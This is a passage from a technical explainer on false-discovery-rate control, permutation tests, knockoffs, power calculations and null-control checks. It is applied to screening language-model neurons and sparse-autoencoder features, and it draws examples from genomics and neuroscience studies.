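2. Predict the label from the confounders, and keep those errors too.
3. Multiply the two errors for each prompt, and divide the mean product by its estimated standard error.
4. Shuffle the labels, repeat steps 2 and 3, and compute the p-value with the added 1.

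Shuffling breaks the link between the label and the confounders, so the shuffled data do not represent conditional independence. But studentising the score keeps the p-value approximately right in large samples, as it does when two groups have unequal variances. This requires both sets of predictions to improve as the data grow, though a very good model for one can make up for a weaker model for the other. If the label is unrelated to both the activation and the confounders, the test is exact at any sample size, even with poor predictions. The test does not adjust for confounders that the researcher left out.

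Ai and Niu tested adjustment on mutation data from 474 cancer cell lines. They simulated an outcome that depended only on certain mutations, then tested 20 others that had no effect of their own. A plain correlation test at the 0.05 level rejected 24.6% of the time, because mutations tend to occur together. Their shuffled test with adjustment rejected 5.0% of the time. When a normal approximation replaced shuffling for the same score, the test rejected only 1.3% of the time for the rarest mutations. For one of these, it detected the largest simulated effect in 42% of trials, compared with 72% for the shuffled test.

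Ai and Niu's main benchmark uses real gene-editing data from melanoma cells. Each test asks whether a particular gene's activity differs in cells with a particular edit, after adjusting for technical differences between cells. The 50 positive controls pair an edit with the gene it targets, and the 950 negative controls use guide molecules that target no gene. Ai and Niu applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at q = 0.05 and averaged the results over 20 random draws of the negative controls. All five methods used the same regression model and differed only in how they obtained p-values.

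| Method | Empirical FDR | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, standard error from the regression model | 4.97% | 74.2% |
| Shuffled labels, standard error from the data | 4.56% | 72.2% |
| Formula without shuffling | 6.56% | 78.0% |
| Sign flips | 58.91% | 75.1% |
| Standardised sign flips | 58.89% | 75.1% |

With 95% of the hypotheses null, exact and independent p-values would give an FDR of 4.75%, and both shuffling methods come close to that. The positive controls and the cells were the same in all 20 draws, so the small difference between the two methods may not hold for other data. Ai and Niu prefer to estimate the standard error from the data because the other version rejected too often in simulations where the regression model had the wrong variance.

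Sign flips failed because they always produce a symmetric distribution of chance scores. The true distribution is highly skewed, because each edit occurs in few cells and many genes are inactive in most cells. A method that assumes symmetry could fail in the same way on SAE features that rarely fire.

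## Does the guarantee hold when neurons are correlated?

The original proof that BH keeps the false discovery rate at or below q assumes independent p-values, and neurons in the same network are far from independent. Later theorems cover some kinds of correlation, and the known violations for normally distributed scores are modest at the values of q researchers use. Correlation matters more for a single list of discoveries, where the share of false ones can be several times higher than q even if the average share stays below q.

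### Why neurons are correlated

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector for every token, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. In Qwen2.5-7B, each of the 37,888 neurons in a layer is the dot product of a fixed row of weights with the same input vector of 3,584 numbers. A neuron's difference in means is therefore the dot product of its row with a single vector, the mean input on harmful prompts minus the mean input on benign ones. All 37,888 scores in the layer depend on the choice of prompts only through the 3,584 numbers in that vector.

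Neurons in different layers are also scored on the same prompts. If the harmful sample happens to include many prompts about chemistry, neurons that respond to chemistry tend to score high in every layer. When two units both lack the property (null units), their differences in means have the same correlation as their activations on single prompts. This correlation can be negative, and it is −1 for two neurons whose rows point in opposite directions.

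### Positive dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that BH still controls the false discovery rate under a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, PRDS requires that learning that a null unit has a higher score never makes high scores in other units less likely.

To state this exactly, let X = (X₁, …, Xₘ) be the scores of all units. A set D of possible score vectors is increasing if raising any of the scores in a vector never takes it out of D. "At least 500 scores are above 3" describes such a set. PRDS requires that

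P( X ∈ D | Xᵢ = x ) never decreases as x increases,

for every increasing set D and every null unit i. The FDR is then at most qm₀/m, the same bound as under independence.

In the proof, let R_i again be the length of the list when unit i's p-value is replaced with 0. A null unit with a uniform p-value contributes

(q/m) × Σ P( R_i = k | p_i ≤ qk/m )

to the FDR, where the sum runs over k from 1 to m. Under independence the condition on p_i makes no difference, so the probabilities add up to 1. Under PRDS, allowing p_i to be larger makes short lists more likely. Each step from k to k + 1 can therefore only raise the probability that R_i is at most k, which keeps the sum at or below 1.

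For one-sided tests on normally distributed scores, PRDS holds if no null unit is negatively correlated with any other unit. Units with the property may be correlated with each other in any way. A network with neurons of opposite sign doesn't meet this condition, although the resulting excess in FDR can be small. *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (2026) gives an example with six null units and two units with the property in which the FDR is 21q/20, or 5.25% when q is 5%.

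### Two-sided tests

A two-sided test can violate PRDS even when every correlation is positive. Suppose a unit with the property has a mean score of 3 standard deviations, and its score has a correlation of 0.5 with a null unit's. If the null unit scores 0, the other unit has an 88% chance of scoring above 2 in absolute value. That chance rises to nearly 100% if the null unit scores 3 and falls to 28% if it scores −3. The two-sided test counts 3 and −3 as equally extreme, and the average chance across the two is 64%. A more extreme score for the null unit therefore makes an extreme score for the other unit less likely.

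For about twenty years, many statisticians believed, with support from extensive simulations, that BH controlled the FDR for two-sided normal tests whatever the correlations. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this with a counterexample that the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. In it, 96% of the units are null, and a shared random factor pushes their scores one way and the scores of units with real effects the other way. For some values of the factor, the null scores become more extreme at the same time as the list of discoveries grows and the BH threshold loosens. At q = 0.01, the FDR exceeds 0.0104 once there are enough tests, an excess small enough to miss easily in a simulation.

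Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, constructed worse cases. With suitable correlations and effects, the FDR can come as close as desired to these values:

| Target q | FDR, two-sided tests | FDR, one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.081 |
| 0.10 | 0.121 | 0.152 |
| 0.20 | 0.231 | 0.280 |

The one-sided cases depend on negative correlations between null units and units with real effects. The ratio of the FDR to q grows without limit as q approaches zero, but so slowly that it is still below 2 at q = 0.01. Lei conjectures that no correlations produce a much higher FDR than these when q is small. This is unproved, so the table shows how high the FDR gets in known examples rather than an upper bound.

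*The FDR-Linking Theorem* (Su, 2018) requires positive dependence only among the null units and allows any relationship between them and the units with real effects. This weaker condition gives a looser upper bound on the FDR, on the order of q log(1/q), however many units the researcher tests.

### P-values from shared shuffles

Permutation p-values depend on both the prompts and the random shuffles. As the number of shuffles grows, each p-value approaches the value it would have if every possible split were used. Sharing shuffles between neurons then makes almost no difference, and the remaining dependence between p-values comes from the neurons themselves.

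The early-stopping proof by Fischer and colleagues requires separate shuffles for each unit and assumes that these limiting values satisfy a slightly stronger form of PRDS. For their other stopping rules, they rely on simulations and an informal argument. They note that researchers usually can't check PRDS for permutation p-values and assume it unless there is explicit evidence against it. In a neural network, pairs of neurons with negatively correlated scores are evidence against it.

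In the related problem of outlier detection, a conformal p-value ranks a new observation against a calibration set of ordinary observations. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that these p-values satisfy PRDS when all the tests share one calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be high, all the p-values rise together. A shared label shuffle, however, can raise one neuron's score while lowering another's, so the proof does not carry over.

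### A correction for any dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli also give a version that needs no assumption about dependence. The researcher runs BH at q/Hₘ instead of q, where

Hₘ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

Qwen2.5-7B has 1,060,864 neurons, so Hₘ is about 14.5, and a screen that targets a 5% false discovery rate has to run BH at about 0.35%.

The sum comes from the worst case for a single null unit. For each j from 1 to m, its p-value falls between (j − 1)q/m and jq/m with probability q/m. BH can then report the unit only if the list has at least j entries. The unit contributes most to the FDR if the list always has exactly j entries, because the unit then makes up 1/j of the list. Adding (q/m) × (1/j) over all j gives qHₘ/m instead of q/m.

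The correction makes BH miss more real effects. In the earlier example with 10,000 real effects, BH found about 7,300 without the correction and finds about 4,200 with it, while Bonferroni found about 900. The correction also raises the minimum number of shuffles by a factor of 14.5. The corrected threshold is still looser than Bonferroni's for any list of 15 or more neurons.

Benjamini and Yekutieli consider the correction unnecessary in most cases, and the distributions that require the full correction are highly artificial. Newer bounds do not yet offer a useful replacement for it in neuron screens. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, prove a bound that does not grow with m, but it requires correlations to fade with the distance between units in a list, and neurons have no such natural order. In Shang and Guo's calculations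 for q = 0.05 with no real effects, the bound is about 15 times q, no better than the factor of 14.5.

Ordinary BH is reasonable for choosing candidates for further experiments, since even in Lei's examples the FDR rises only from 5% to about 8%. A researcher who needs a proven limit on the FDR can use the correction.

### The average and the individual list

Suppose no neuron has the property and all the neurons are so strongly correlated that they have the same p-value. If this p-value is above 0.05, BH at q = 0.05 selects no neurons. If it is 0.05 or less, even the largest p-value meets its threshold of mq/m = q, and BH selects all 1,060,864 neurons. This happens 5% of the time. The false discovery proportion is 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise, so the FDR is exactly 0.05. The guarantee holds, but a researcher who gets the long list has only false discoveries.

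Weaker correlation has a milder version of this effect. Return to the example with 10,000 real effects, and suppose a shared random factor gives every pair of scores a correlation of 0.1. By the normal approximation, BH at q = 0.05 gives these results:

| Value of the shared factor | Neurons reported | False discoveries | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (5th percentile) | 4,900 | 12 | 0.2% |
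| Median | 7,600 | 190 | 2.5% |
| High (95th percentile) | 10,900 | 1,900 | 17% |

All the correlations are positive and the tests are one-sided, so Benjamini and Yekutieli's theorem guarantees that the share of discoveries that are false stays below 5% on average. But in one study out of 20, the share is 17% or more. A long list of discoveries doesn't mean the share is low, because the factor that adds true discoveries adds false ones faster.

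### The empirical null

The statistician Bradley Efron argued in 2007 that researchers can use the scores to tell which kind of sample they have. In the example, when the shared factor is at its 95th percentile, the null scores have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.95, instead of 0 and 1. Since 99% of the neurons are null, this shift is visible in a histogram of all the scores.

Efron's method fits a normal curve to the middle of the histogram, where nearly all the scores should come from null neurons. This fitted curve, the empirical null, replaces the standard normal distribution for calculating p-values. In the example, a neuron then needs a score of 3.45 instead of 3.09 to get p = 0.001. About 1,050 null neurons pass, as intended, instead of about 3,500.

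If the factor raises some neurons' scores and lowers others', the histogram becomes wider or narrower instead of shifting. With a standard deviation of 1.14 instead of 1, 3.4 times as many null neurons score above 3.09. Computing permutation p-values separately for each neuron does not correct for this, because each neuron's shuffled scores average over many values of the factor, while the real scores all share one value.

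The method assumes that most neurons are null. In a contrast like Zhao and colleagues', where almost every neuron differs, the middle of the histogram would include real differences. With an empirical null, these differences would count as background, and the test would select neurons that stand out from the rest of the network. That list may be more useful, but the null hypothesis is no longer that a neuron responds equally to both kinds of prompts.

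### The largest score in each shuffle

Shared shuffles contain information about correlation that separate p-values discard. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young used it in 1993 to control the family-wise error rate. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* applies the same idea to its highest-scoring feature, and it extends to a whole list:

1. For each shuffle of the labels, compute every unit's score and record the largest.
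2. For each unit, count the recorded maxima that are at least as large as its real score.
3. Add 1 to this count and divide by B + 1 to get the unit's adjusted p-value.
4. Report the units whose adjusted p-value is at most 0.05.

The list contains a false discovery only if the highest real score among the null units exceeds nearly all the shuffled maxima. If the joint distribution of the null units' activations is the same under both labels, this score is equally likely to have any rank among the null units' highest scores from the shuffles. Taking each shuffled maximum over all the units, including those with the property, can only make the test stricter. The probability of any false discovery is therefore at most 5%.

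This method needs far fewer shuffles than Bonferroni because it compares each score with the maxima directly. For any number of units, 19 shuffles are enough in principle to report a unit at the 0.05 level, and 1,000 give a fairly precise threshold. The scores must be on a common scale, such as the AUROC, or the most variable units will dominate the maximum.

The gain in power depends on how strong the correlations are. For a million normally distributed scores, the Bonferroni threshold is 5.33 standard deviations. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the maximum-score threshold is only slightly lower, at about 5.29. With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 4.65, and the share of real effects found in the example rises from 9% to 26%.

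### Bounds on the false discovery proportion

Shared shuffles can also bound the share of false discoveries on a particular list. Tusher and colleagues estimated this share for genes using the average count under shuffled labels. According to Hemerik and Goeman, their related work was the first to put a confidence interval around that estimate. The confidence bound uses a high percentile of the counts instead of their average.

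Suppose a researcher fixes a threshold of 3.09 in advance and 10,000 neurons pass it. When the labels are shuffled, about 1,060 pass on average, which suggests that about 11% of the 10,000 are false discoveries. But if every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.1, the count varies widely between shuffles, and in 5% of them about 3,600 or more neurons pass. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 36% of the 10,000 are false discoveries.

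If the null units' joint distribution is the same under both labels, the number of null units that pass with the real labels is one more draw from the same distribution as the shuffled counts of null units. With probability 95%, it is no higher than the 95th percentile of those shuffled counts. The researcher doesn't need to know which units are null, because each shuffled count of all units is at least as high as the count of null units alone and can be used in its place. Hemerik and Goeman note that the real labeling must be included among the shuffles, for the same reason that a permutation p-value needs the added 1.

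This bound covers one threshold chosen in advance. *Permutation-based simultaneous confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion* (2018) concerns bounds that hold for many thresholds at once. Hemerik describes methods that bound the number of true discoveries in every subset of the units, with a high probability that all the bounds are correct together. A researcher can therefore choose a subset after seeing the results, such as the neurons in one layer, and still have a valid bound for it.

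### Knockoffs

Another approach controls the FDR under any correlation between features, if the researcher knows how the features are distributed. For each feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy, called a knockoff, without using the labels. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.

The researcher then trains one model to predict the label from the features and the knockoffs together. If βⱼ is the model's coefficient for feature j and β̃ⱼ is the coefficient for its knockoff, the feature's score is

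Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|.

A null feature is no more useful than its knockoff, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of scores at or below −t therefore indicates how many null features have scores at or above t. The procedure reports every feature with Wⱼ ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q.

The null hypothesis here is conditional independence, meaning that a feature adds no information about the label once all the other features are known. A feature can have very different activations on positive and negative reviews and still be null, if the other features already contain the same information.

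*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, labeled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, generated knockoffs from a normal distribution with matching covariances, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that favors small coefficients. At q = 0.1, the procedure selected 129 features.

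Setting q = 0.1 limits the average share of false positives over repetitions to 10%. The share among these 129 could be larger, although Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report that it is at most 10%. Knockoffs are also random, and the study used a single random seed, so another set of knockoffs would probably give a somewhat different list.

### The normal model of sparse activations

The 10% limit depends on the knockoffs matching the features' true distribution. Enkhbayar mentions this assumption in the abstract, but the introduction describes the guarantee as needing no assumption of normality. SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The feature with the third-highest score is zero on 94.8% of the inputs, while a normally distributed knockoff is almost never exactly zero and is sometimes negative. Swapping the two would change the joint distribution.

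The score of a null feature may then be more likely to have one sign than the other. The knockoffs reproduce the correlations between features but not more complicated relationships, such as a feature that is active only when another is inactive. If such a relationship helps to predict sentiment, a null feature can get a larger coefficient than its knockoff. The true FDR could be above or below 10%, and we can't tell which from the theorem.

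Choosing the 512 most active features causes less trouble for the error rate, because the choice did not use the labels, but it does narrow the conclusion. The test covers 1.6% of the SAE's features and leaves out many that fire rarely, even if they respond strongly to sentiment when they fire. It also conditions only on the other 511 features, so a selected feature might add nothing once the model also has the 32,256 features that Enkhbayar left out.

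### Are the unselected features noise?

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The 25% is just the share of features that the procedure selected, 129 of 512. The other 75% may include features that do carry information about sentiment but that the test lacked the power to detect.

The scores suggest that the selection missed some informative features. Null features should have positive and negative scores equally often, but 332 of the 512 scores were positive and at most 180 were negative. If the knockoffs were valid, this excess of at least 152 would mean that about 150 or more features carry information, with a chance error of roughly 20. The selected list is shorter than that, and some of its features are probably false discoveries.

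Correlation between features makes misses more likely. If two features carry nearly the same information, each adds little once the model has the other, and the penalty may leave one with a coefficient near zero. Near-duplicates also affect the other features in this study, because the method uses one number to set how far all the knockoffs can differ from their originals. That number is at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. A single pair of near-duplicates makes that eigenvalue small, so every knockoff becomes hard to tell apart from its original and the test loses power.

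Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative scores, down to −0.445, as misleading patterns that correlate with sentiment only in this dataset. The method doesn't support this, because a null feature's score is as likely to be strongly negative as strongly positive. A negative score means that the feature's knockoff, which was generated without the labels, got the larger coefficient by chance.

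## How many real neurons will the screen find, and how can its error rate be checked?

BH limits the share of false discoveries on the list, but the list may still contain few real ones. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (2025) notes that a procedure that selects nothing has a false discovery rate of zero and misses everything. A researcher planning a screen therefore also needs to estimate its power. Both the power and the error rate depend on assumptions about the data, which the researcher can test by running the screen on data with known answers.

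### The power calculation

BH sets its threshold from the data, so a power calculation has to predict the threshold first. Suppose a share π₁ of the neurons has the property, and the screen finds a share P of those. At a threshold t, the share of all neurons that pass is about

(1 − π₁)t + π₁P.

*Asymptotic Results on Adaptive False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedures* describes the BH threshold as the largest t at which a plot of this share against t crosses the line t/q. Setting the two equal gives

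t = qπ₁P / (1 − q(1 − π₁)).

*Computing Power and Sample Size for the False Discovery Rate* (Ni, Seffernick and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to plan genomic studies. If q = 0.05, 1% of neurons have the property and power is 80%, the threshold is 0.00042.

With 200 prompts of each kind, the difference in means has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations. To pass a one-sided test at 0.00042, a neuron needs an observed difference of 3.34 standard errors. It has an 80% chance of passing if its true difference is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, which makes the true difference 0.42 standard deviations. Under the Bonferroni correction, the true difference must be 0.62 standard deviations for the same 80% chance. For two-sided tests, the figures are 0.44 and 0.63.

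The table shows how much stricter the threshold becomes as the property gets rarer. It assumes one-sided tests on the 1,060,864 neurons of Qwen2.5-7B, with 80% power:

| Share of neurons with the property | Threshold | Detectable difference with 200 prompts of each kind | Prompts of each kind to detect a difference of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.021 | 0.29 | 420 |
| 10% | 0.0042 | 0.35 | 600 |
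| 1% | 0.00042 | 0.42 | 870 |
| 0.1% | 0.000042 | 0.48 | 1,140 |
| 0.01% | 0.0000042 | 0.53 | 1,400 |
| Any (Bonferroni) | 0.000000047 | 0.62 | 1,910 |

With fewer prompts, a BH screen misses more real neurons, and each miss makes the threshold stricter for the rest. In the earlier example, 10,000 neurons had a true difference of 0.4, and the screen found 73% of them with 200 prompts of each kind. It would find 99% with 400 prompts, 18% with 100, and only about 0.5% with 50. If the threshold had stayed at its level for 200 prompts, the screen would have found 29% with 100.

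A researcher can also gain power by accepting more false discoveries. Ni and colleagues suggest that a laboratory might reasonably accept a list of 100 genes of which only half are real, if it plans to follow them all up. The gain is modest in a neuron screen, where raising q from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the detectable difference from 0.42 to 0.37.

The power P is an average, and a particular screen may find a much smaller share. *Average Power and λ-power in Multiple Testing Scenarios* (2018) therefore also calculates the λ-power, which is the probability that the share found exceeds a chosen value λ. If only ten neurons have the property and the screen finds each independently with probability 80%, it finds at least eight 68% of the time. Correlation also makes the share vary in large screens. In the earlier example with correlated scores, excluding the most extreme 10% of studies, the share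 found ranged from about 49% to 90%.

A neuron's absence from the list is weak evidence that it lacks the property. At a threshold of 0.00042, the screen misses a neuron with a true difference of 0.2 in 91% of studies. A confidence interval is more informative for a neuron chosen in advance. If its observed difference is 0.05, the 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.25, so a true difference of 0.2 is still plausible but 0.4 is not.

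### Features that rarely fire

Many SAE features fire on so few prompts that they cannot pass at all. Suppose a feature fires on three of 400 prompts, all three of them among the 200 harmful ones. A random shuffle labels all three as harmful with probability

(200/400) × (199/399) × (198/398) = 0.124.

Each of these shuffles gives the same score as the real labels, so the one-sided p-value cannot be below 0.124. Using a different score or more shuffles would not lower this limit.

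A feature that fires on no benign prompts must fire on at least 12 harmful ones to pass the threshold of 0.00042. With 11, its p-value is 0.000424, which is slightly too high. A feature that fires on one benign prompt must fire on at least 14 harmful ones.

This matters for features that respond to a narrow kind of harmful request. If a feature fires on 3% of harmful prompts and never on benign ones, it fires on an average of six of the 200 harmful prompts, and on 12 or more only about 2% of the time. With 500 prompts of each kind, the screen would find it about 80% of the time. The researcher could also collect more prompts of the kind that activates the feature.

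Rare features also make BH too strict for the others. Its estimate of the expected number of false positives, mt, counts every feature. If three quarters of the features fire on fewer than 12 prompts, they can't produce any false positives at 0.00042, so mt is at least four times too high. Heller and Gur (2011) show in *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* that BH can be highly conservative for such data, and apply more powerful alternatives to reports of drug side effects. *DiscreteFDR* (2019) describes software for this kind of correction, which roughly replaces mt with the sum of each feature's probability of getting a p-value at or below t by chance. The looser threshold helps features that fire often enough, but a feature with three firings still can't pass.

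### When trivial differences pass

A very large set of prompts creates the opposite problem, because a test with enough samples will detect even slight effects. The usual null hypothesis is that a neuron's activations are exactly unrelated to the label, and *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* argues that the corresponding hypothesis for genes is implausible. Genes are highly interconnected, so a treatment that affects some of them probably affects most of them slightly. The same argument applies to neurons, which share their inputs.

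Suppose every neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has a true difference between harmful and benign prompts, and these differences are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two-sided tests with BH at q = 0.05 would then report about 21,000 neurons with 200 prompts of each kind, 530,000 with 2,000 and 890,000 with 20,000. The length of the list mainly reflects the number of prompts, and none of the reported neurons is a false discovery, because no neuron has a difference of exactly zero.

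The remedy is to test whether the difference exceeds a minimum e that the researcher considers worth reporting. The null hypothesis becomes that the true difference lies between −e and e. Vaes, Khan and Mombaerts (2014), in *Statistical analysis of differential gene expression relative to a fold change threshold*, apply this approach to genes for smell receptors in mice. *Topconfects*, a paper on ranking genes by effect size, gives the p-value from a standard method called TREAT:

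p = [1 − F((|x| − e)/s)] + [1 − F((|x| + e)/s)],

where x is the observed difference, s is its standard error and F is the cumulative distribution function of the t distribution. For a neuron with x = 0.4 and s = 0.1, the ordinary two-sided p-value is about 0.00006. With a minimum of e = 0.2, it rises to 0.023.

To pass a threshold of 0.00042, a neuron needs an observed difference of about 0.53 with 200 prompts of each kind, 0.31 with 2,000 and 0.23 with 20,000. More prompts therefore bring the list closer to the set of neurons whose true difference is above 0.2, about 48,000 in this example. For a one-sided permutation test, the researcher subtracts e from every harmful activation before shuffling and uses the studentised score.

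Many studies instead combine an ordinary p-value with a separate limit on the observed effect. Ma and colleagues required a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of at most 0.01, an AUROC of at least 0.6 and a Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, of at least 0.3. For normally distributed activations, an AUROC of 0.6 corresponds to a d of 0.36, so the AUROC limit is the stricter of the two. These limits remove trivial differences, but they apply to the observed effect, which can be larger than the true one. With the 1,000 samples of each kind that Ma and colleagues used, a feature with a true d of 0.25 would exceed the limit of 0.3 about 13% of the time. *edgeR v4*, which describes widely used software for gene data, warns that combining a p-value with an effect limit in this way can fail to control the false discovery rate.

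A researcher with no natural minimum effect e in mind can repeat the test for many values of e. *Topconfects* ranks genes by the largest e at which each would still be on the list at the chosen false discovery rate.

### Running the screen on shuffled labels

To check the error rate, the researcher can shuffle the labels and rerun the whole screen, including any step that used the labels, such as choosing a layer. Shuffling creates the global null, so a valid BH procedure returns an empty list in at least a fraction 1 − q of these runs (95% for q = 0.05).

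This check exposed a serious problem with DESeq2 and edgeR, two of the most popular programs for finding genes that differ between groups. In *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2022) ran both programs on 109 tumour samples taken before or during an immunotherapy. At a target false discovery rate of 5%, DESeq2 reported 144 genes and edgeR reported 319. Li and colleagues then shuffled the before/during labels 1,000 times. DESeq2 reported more genes than it had with the real labels in 85% of the shuffled datasets, and edgeR did so in 79%.

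Of edgeR's 319 original genes, 194 also appeared in at least half of the shuffled datasets. Both programs assume that the counts follow a particular distribution, and outliers violated that assumption. Genes with large apparent differences were especially likely to be false discoveries. The false discoveries included many genes related to immunity, so a researcher could easily have found a biological explanation for them. Outlying activations could cause the same problem in neuron screens that use a formula-based test, such as Welch's t-test.

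The number of shuffled runs limits what the check can show. A procedure that reports at least one neuron in 14% of shuffled runs has a 5% chance of giving 20 empty lists in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of shuffled runs give a non-empty list takes 59 runs, all with empty lists. The researcher should also record the length of any list that isn't empty, because correlated neurons can produce rare but very long ones.

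The check can also miss a mistake made in both the check and the test. If a researcher shuffles tokens instead of documents in both, the lists will be empty about as often as they should be, even though the test rejects far too often on real data. Because no neuron has the property in any of these runs, the check can't measure power or show whether BH controls the false discovery rate when some effects are real.

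### Planting a known signal

To measure power, the researcher can add an effect of known size and see whether the screen finds it. In a neuron screen this could work as follows:

1. Shuffle the labels, so that no neuron has the property.
2. Choose some neurons at random and raise their activations on the prompts now labeled harmful, for example by 0.4 standard deviations.
3. Run the screen, and count how many of the chosen neurons it reports and how many others.
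4. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

The averages estimate both the power to detect effects of that size and the false discovery rate when some effects are real. If the screen misses most of the planted neurons, whether from too few prompts or too few shuffles, an empty list from the real labels is only weak evidence that no neurons have such effects.

Researchers can also use planted signals to compare selection methods. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) simulated data in which known units carried real information. Picking the units with the highest average scores selected at least one wrong unit in almost every simulation. It also found only about half of the real ones at every sample size, because the scores did not use the labels. The paper's method tests clusters of related units before single units. It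 kept the family-wise error rate close to its target, and in the basic scenario its power approached 1 with 2,000 or more samples. Power was lowest for single units, which have the strictest thresholds.

The way a researcher plants the signal can create false discoveries. Li and colleagues kept the real differences in some genes and shuffled the others, and most of the programs they compared then normalised each sample. Hejblum, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*, showed that shuffling before normalising was a mistake. Normalising adjusts each gene's count for the sample's total, so moving a high count into a sample with a low total made the gene look far more active there. Shuffled genes therefore differed between the groups after normalisation. When Hejblum and colleagues normalised before shuffling, the false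 discovery rate stayed close to its target on the full dataset.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"*, accepted this criticism. In their own simulation at a target of 5%, the false discovery rate was 7.9% with normalisation and 3.5% without it. The two groups still disagree about which test performs best. The result from fully shuffled data still holds, because shuffling leaves no gene with a real difference that could distort the others. In a neuron screen, a researcher who rescales each prompt's activations should do so before planting the signal.

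The estimated power applies only to effects like the planted ones. Ge and colleagues explain that the original comparison kept the genes that all six programs found at a false discovery rate of 0.0001%. Those effects are strong, so the power for typical real effects would be lower.

### Both checks in one pipeline

*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with both checks built in. The system looks for properties of DNA and RNA sequences that predict a label, such as whether an enzyme pauses at a site. It computes each property's AUROC on held-out sequences, gets a p-value from 100,000 shuffles with the added 1, and applies BH along with two stricter corrections. It then repeats the analysis on shuffled labels, where it should report nothing. For the planted signal, it keeps the real sequences but simulates labels that depend on five known properties, and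 the analysis should find those five. An analysis can't continue if either check fails.

One shuffled run can't reliably distinguish a valid procedure from a faulty one. A valid BH procedure at q = 0.05 could fail the test one time in 20, while a faulty one that reports something in 30% of shuffled runs would pass 70% of the time. Saveliev and colleagues also check whether the p-values under shuffled labels are close to uniform, which uses more of the data. Their planted signal measures only recovery, because properties correlated with the five planted ones are also associated with the simulated labels, so reporting them is not an error.

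They calculate that the lowest AUROC distinguishable from chance is 0.504 in a held-out set of 99,935 sites in human genes and 0.584 in one of 178 RNA segments. These figures match a single two-sided test at the 0.05 level. At a one-sided threshold of 0.00042, a property would need an AUROC of about 0.65 in the smaller set. The larger set can therefore detect properties with almost no predictive value, while the smaller one can miss useful ones.

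### Errors that shuffling cannot reveal

Saveliev and colleagues warn that neither resampling nor shuffling can detect a confounder that predicts the label. Shuffling breaks the label's link to a confounder just as it breaks the link to a real effect, so the lists from shuffled labels are empty in both cases.

In *Optogenetic Modulation Fraction*, Nanda (2026) reanalysed data that could reveal this kind of error: recordings of 4,112 neurons from eight sessions with mice. In five sessions, some of the neurons had a protein that makes them fire in response to light. In the other three, the controls, none did. Nanda tested whether pulses of light changed how soon each neuron fired, and 526 neurons (12.8%) passed BH.

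To check the method, Nanda shifted all the light pulses in each session by the same random amount and repeated the analysis 20 times. No neurons passed BH in any of the 20 runs, so the corrected analysis does not seem to produce discoveries when the timing of the light is irrelevant. Without the correction, an average of 3.1% of neurons passed with shifted pulses, compared with 20.9% with the real ones.

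But with the real pulses, BH also reported 47 of the 1,551 neurons in the control sessions (3.0%). Nanda compares the control rates with a nominal false positive rate of 5%, but BH's p-value threshold was about 0.0064, so only about ten control neurons should have passed by chance. Some of the others may have responded because the mice could see the light, as Nanda suggests. Shifting the pulses removes such a response along with any effect of the protein, so the 20 empty lists could not reveal it.

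If 3.0% of the neurons in the other five sessions passed for the same reasons as in the controls, they would account for about 78 of the 479 neurons reported there, or 16%. These neurons may well respond to light, but not because of the protein.

A neuron screen can use a similar control. If the harmful and benign prompts come from different collections, a researcher can run the same screen on two collections of benign prompts. If more neurons pass than expected by chance, the excess shows how many can pass because the collections differ in something other than harm.

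Another option is to run the screen on features that should fail it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) screened SAE features for those that fire unusually often before a particular next token, and tried the screen on 16 artificial features, such as random directions and features with scrambled coordinates. The screen rejected all 16. The study also tested real features that had passed the screen by removing them from the model's activations. Only 45% affected predictions of their own token more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The 45% may be too low, because the removal test could have missed some real effects. Even so, a screen that rejects every artificial feature can still accept many real features whose role in the model remains unconfirmed.

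## What happens when the list is split, filtered or ranked?

BH limits the false discovery rate of the complete list it returns. Researchers often then count the neurons in each layer, drop those with small effects or discuss only the strongest ten, but BH does not guarantee the same limit for these parts of the list. A limit on the family-wise error rate still holds for them, because if the complete list has no false discoveries, no part of it has any.

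### Splitting the list by layer

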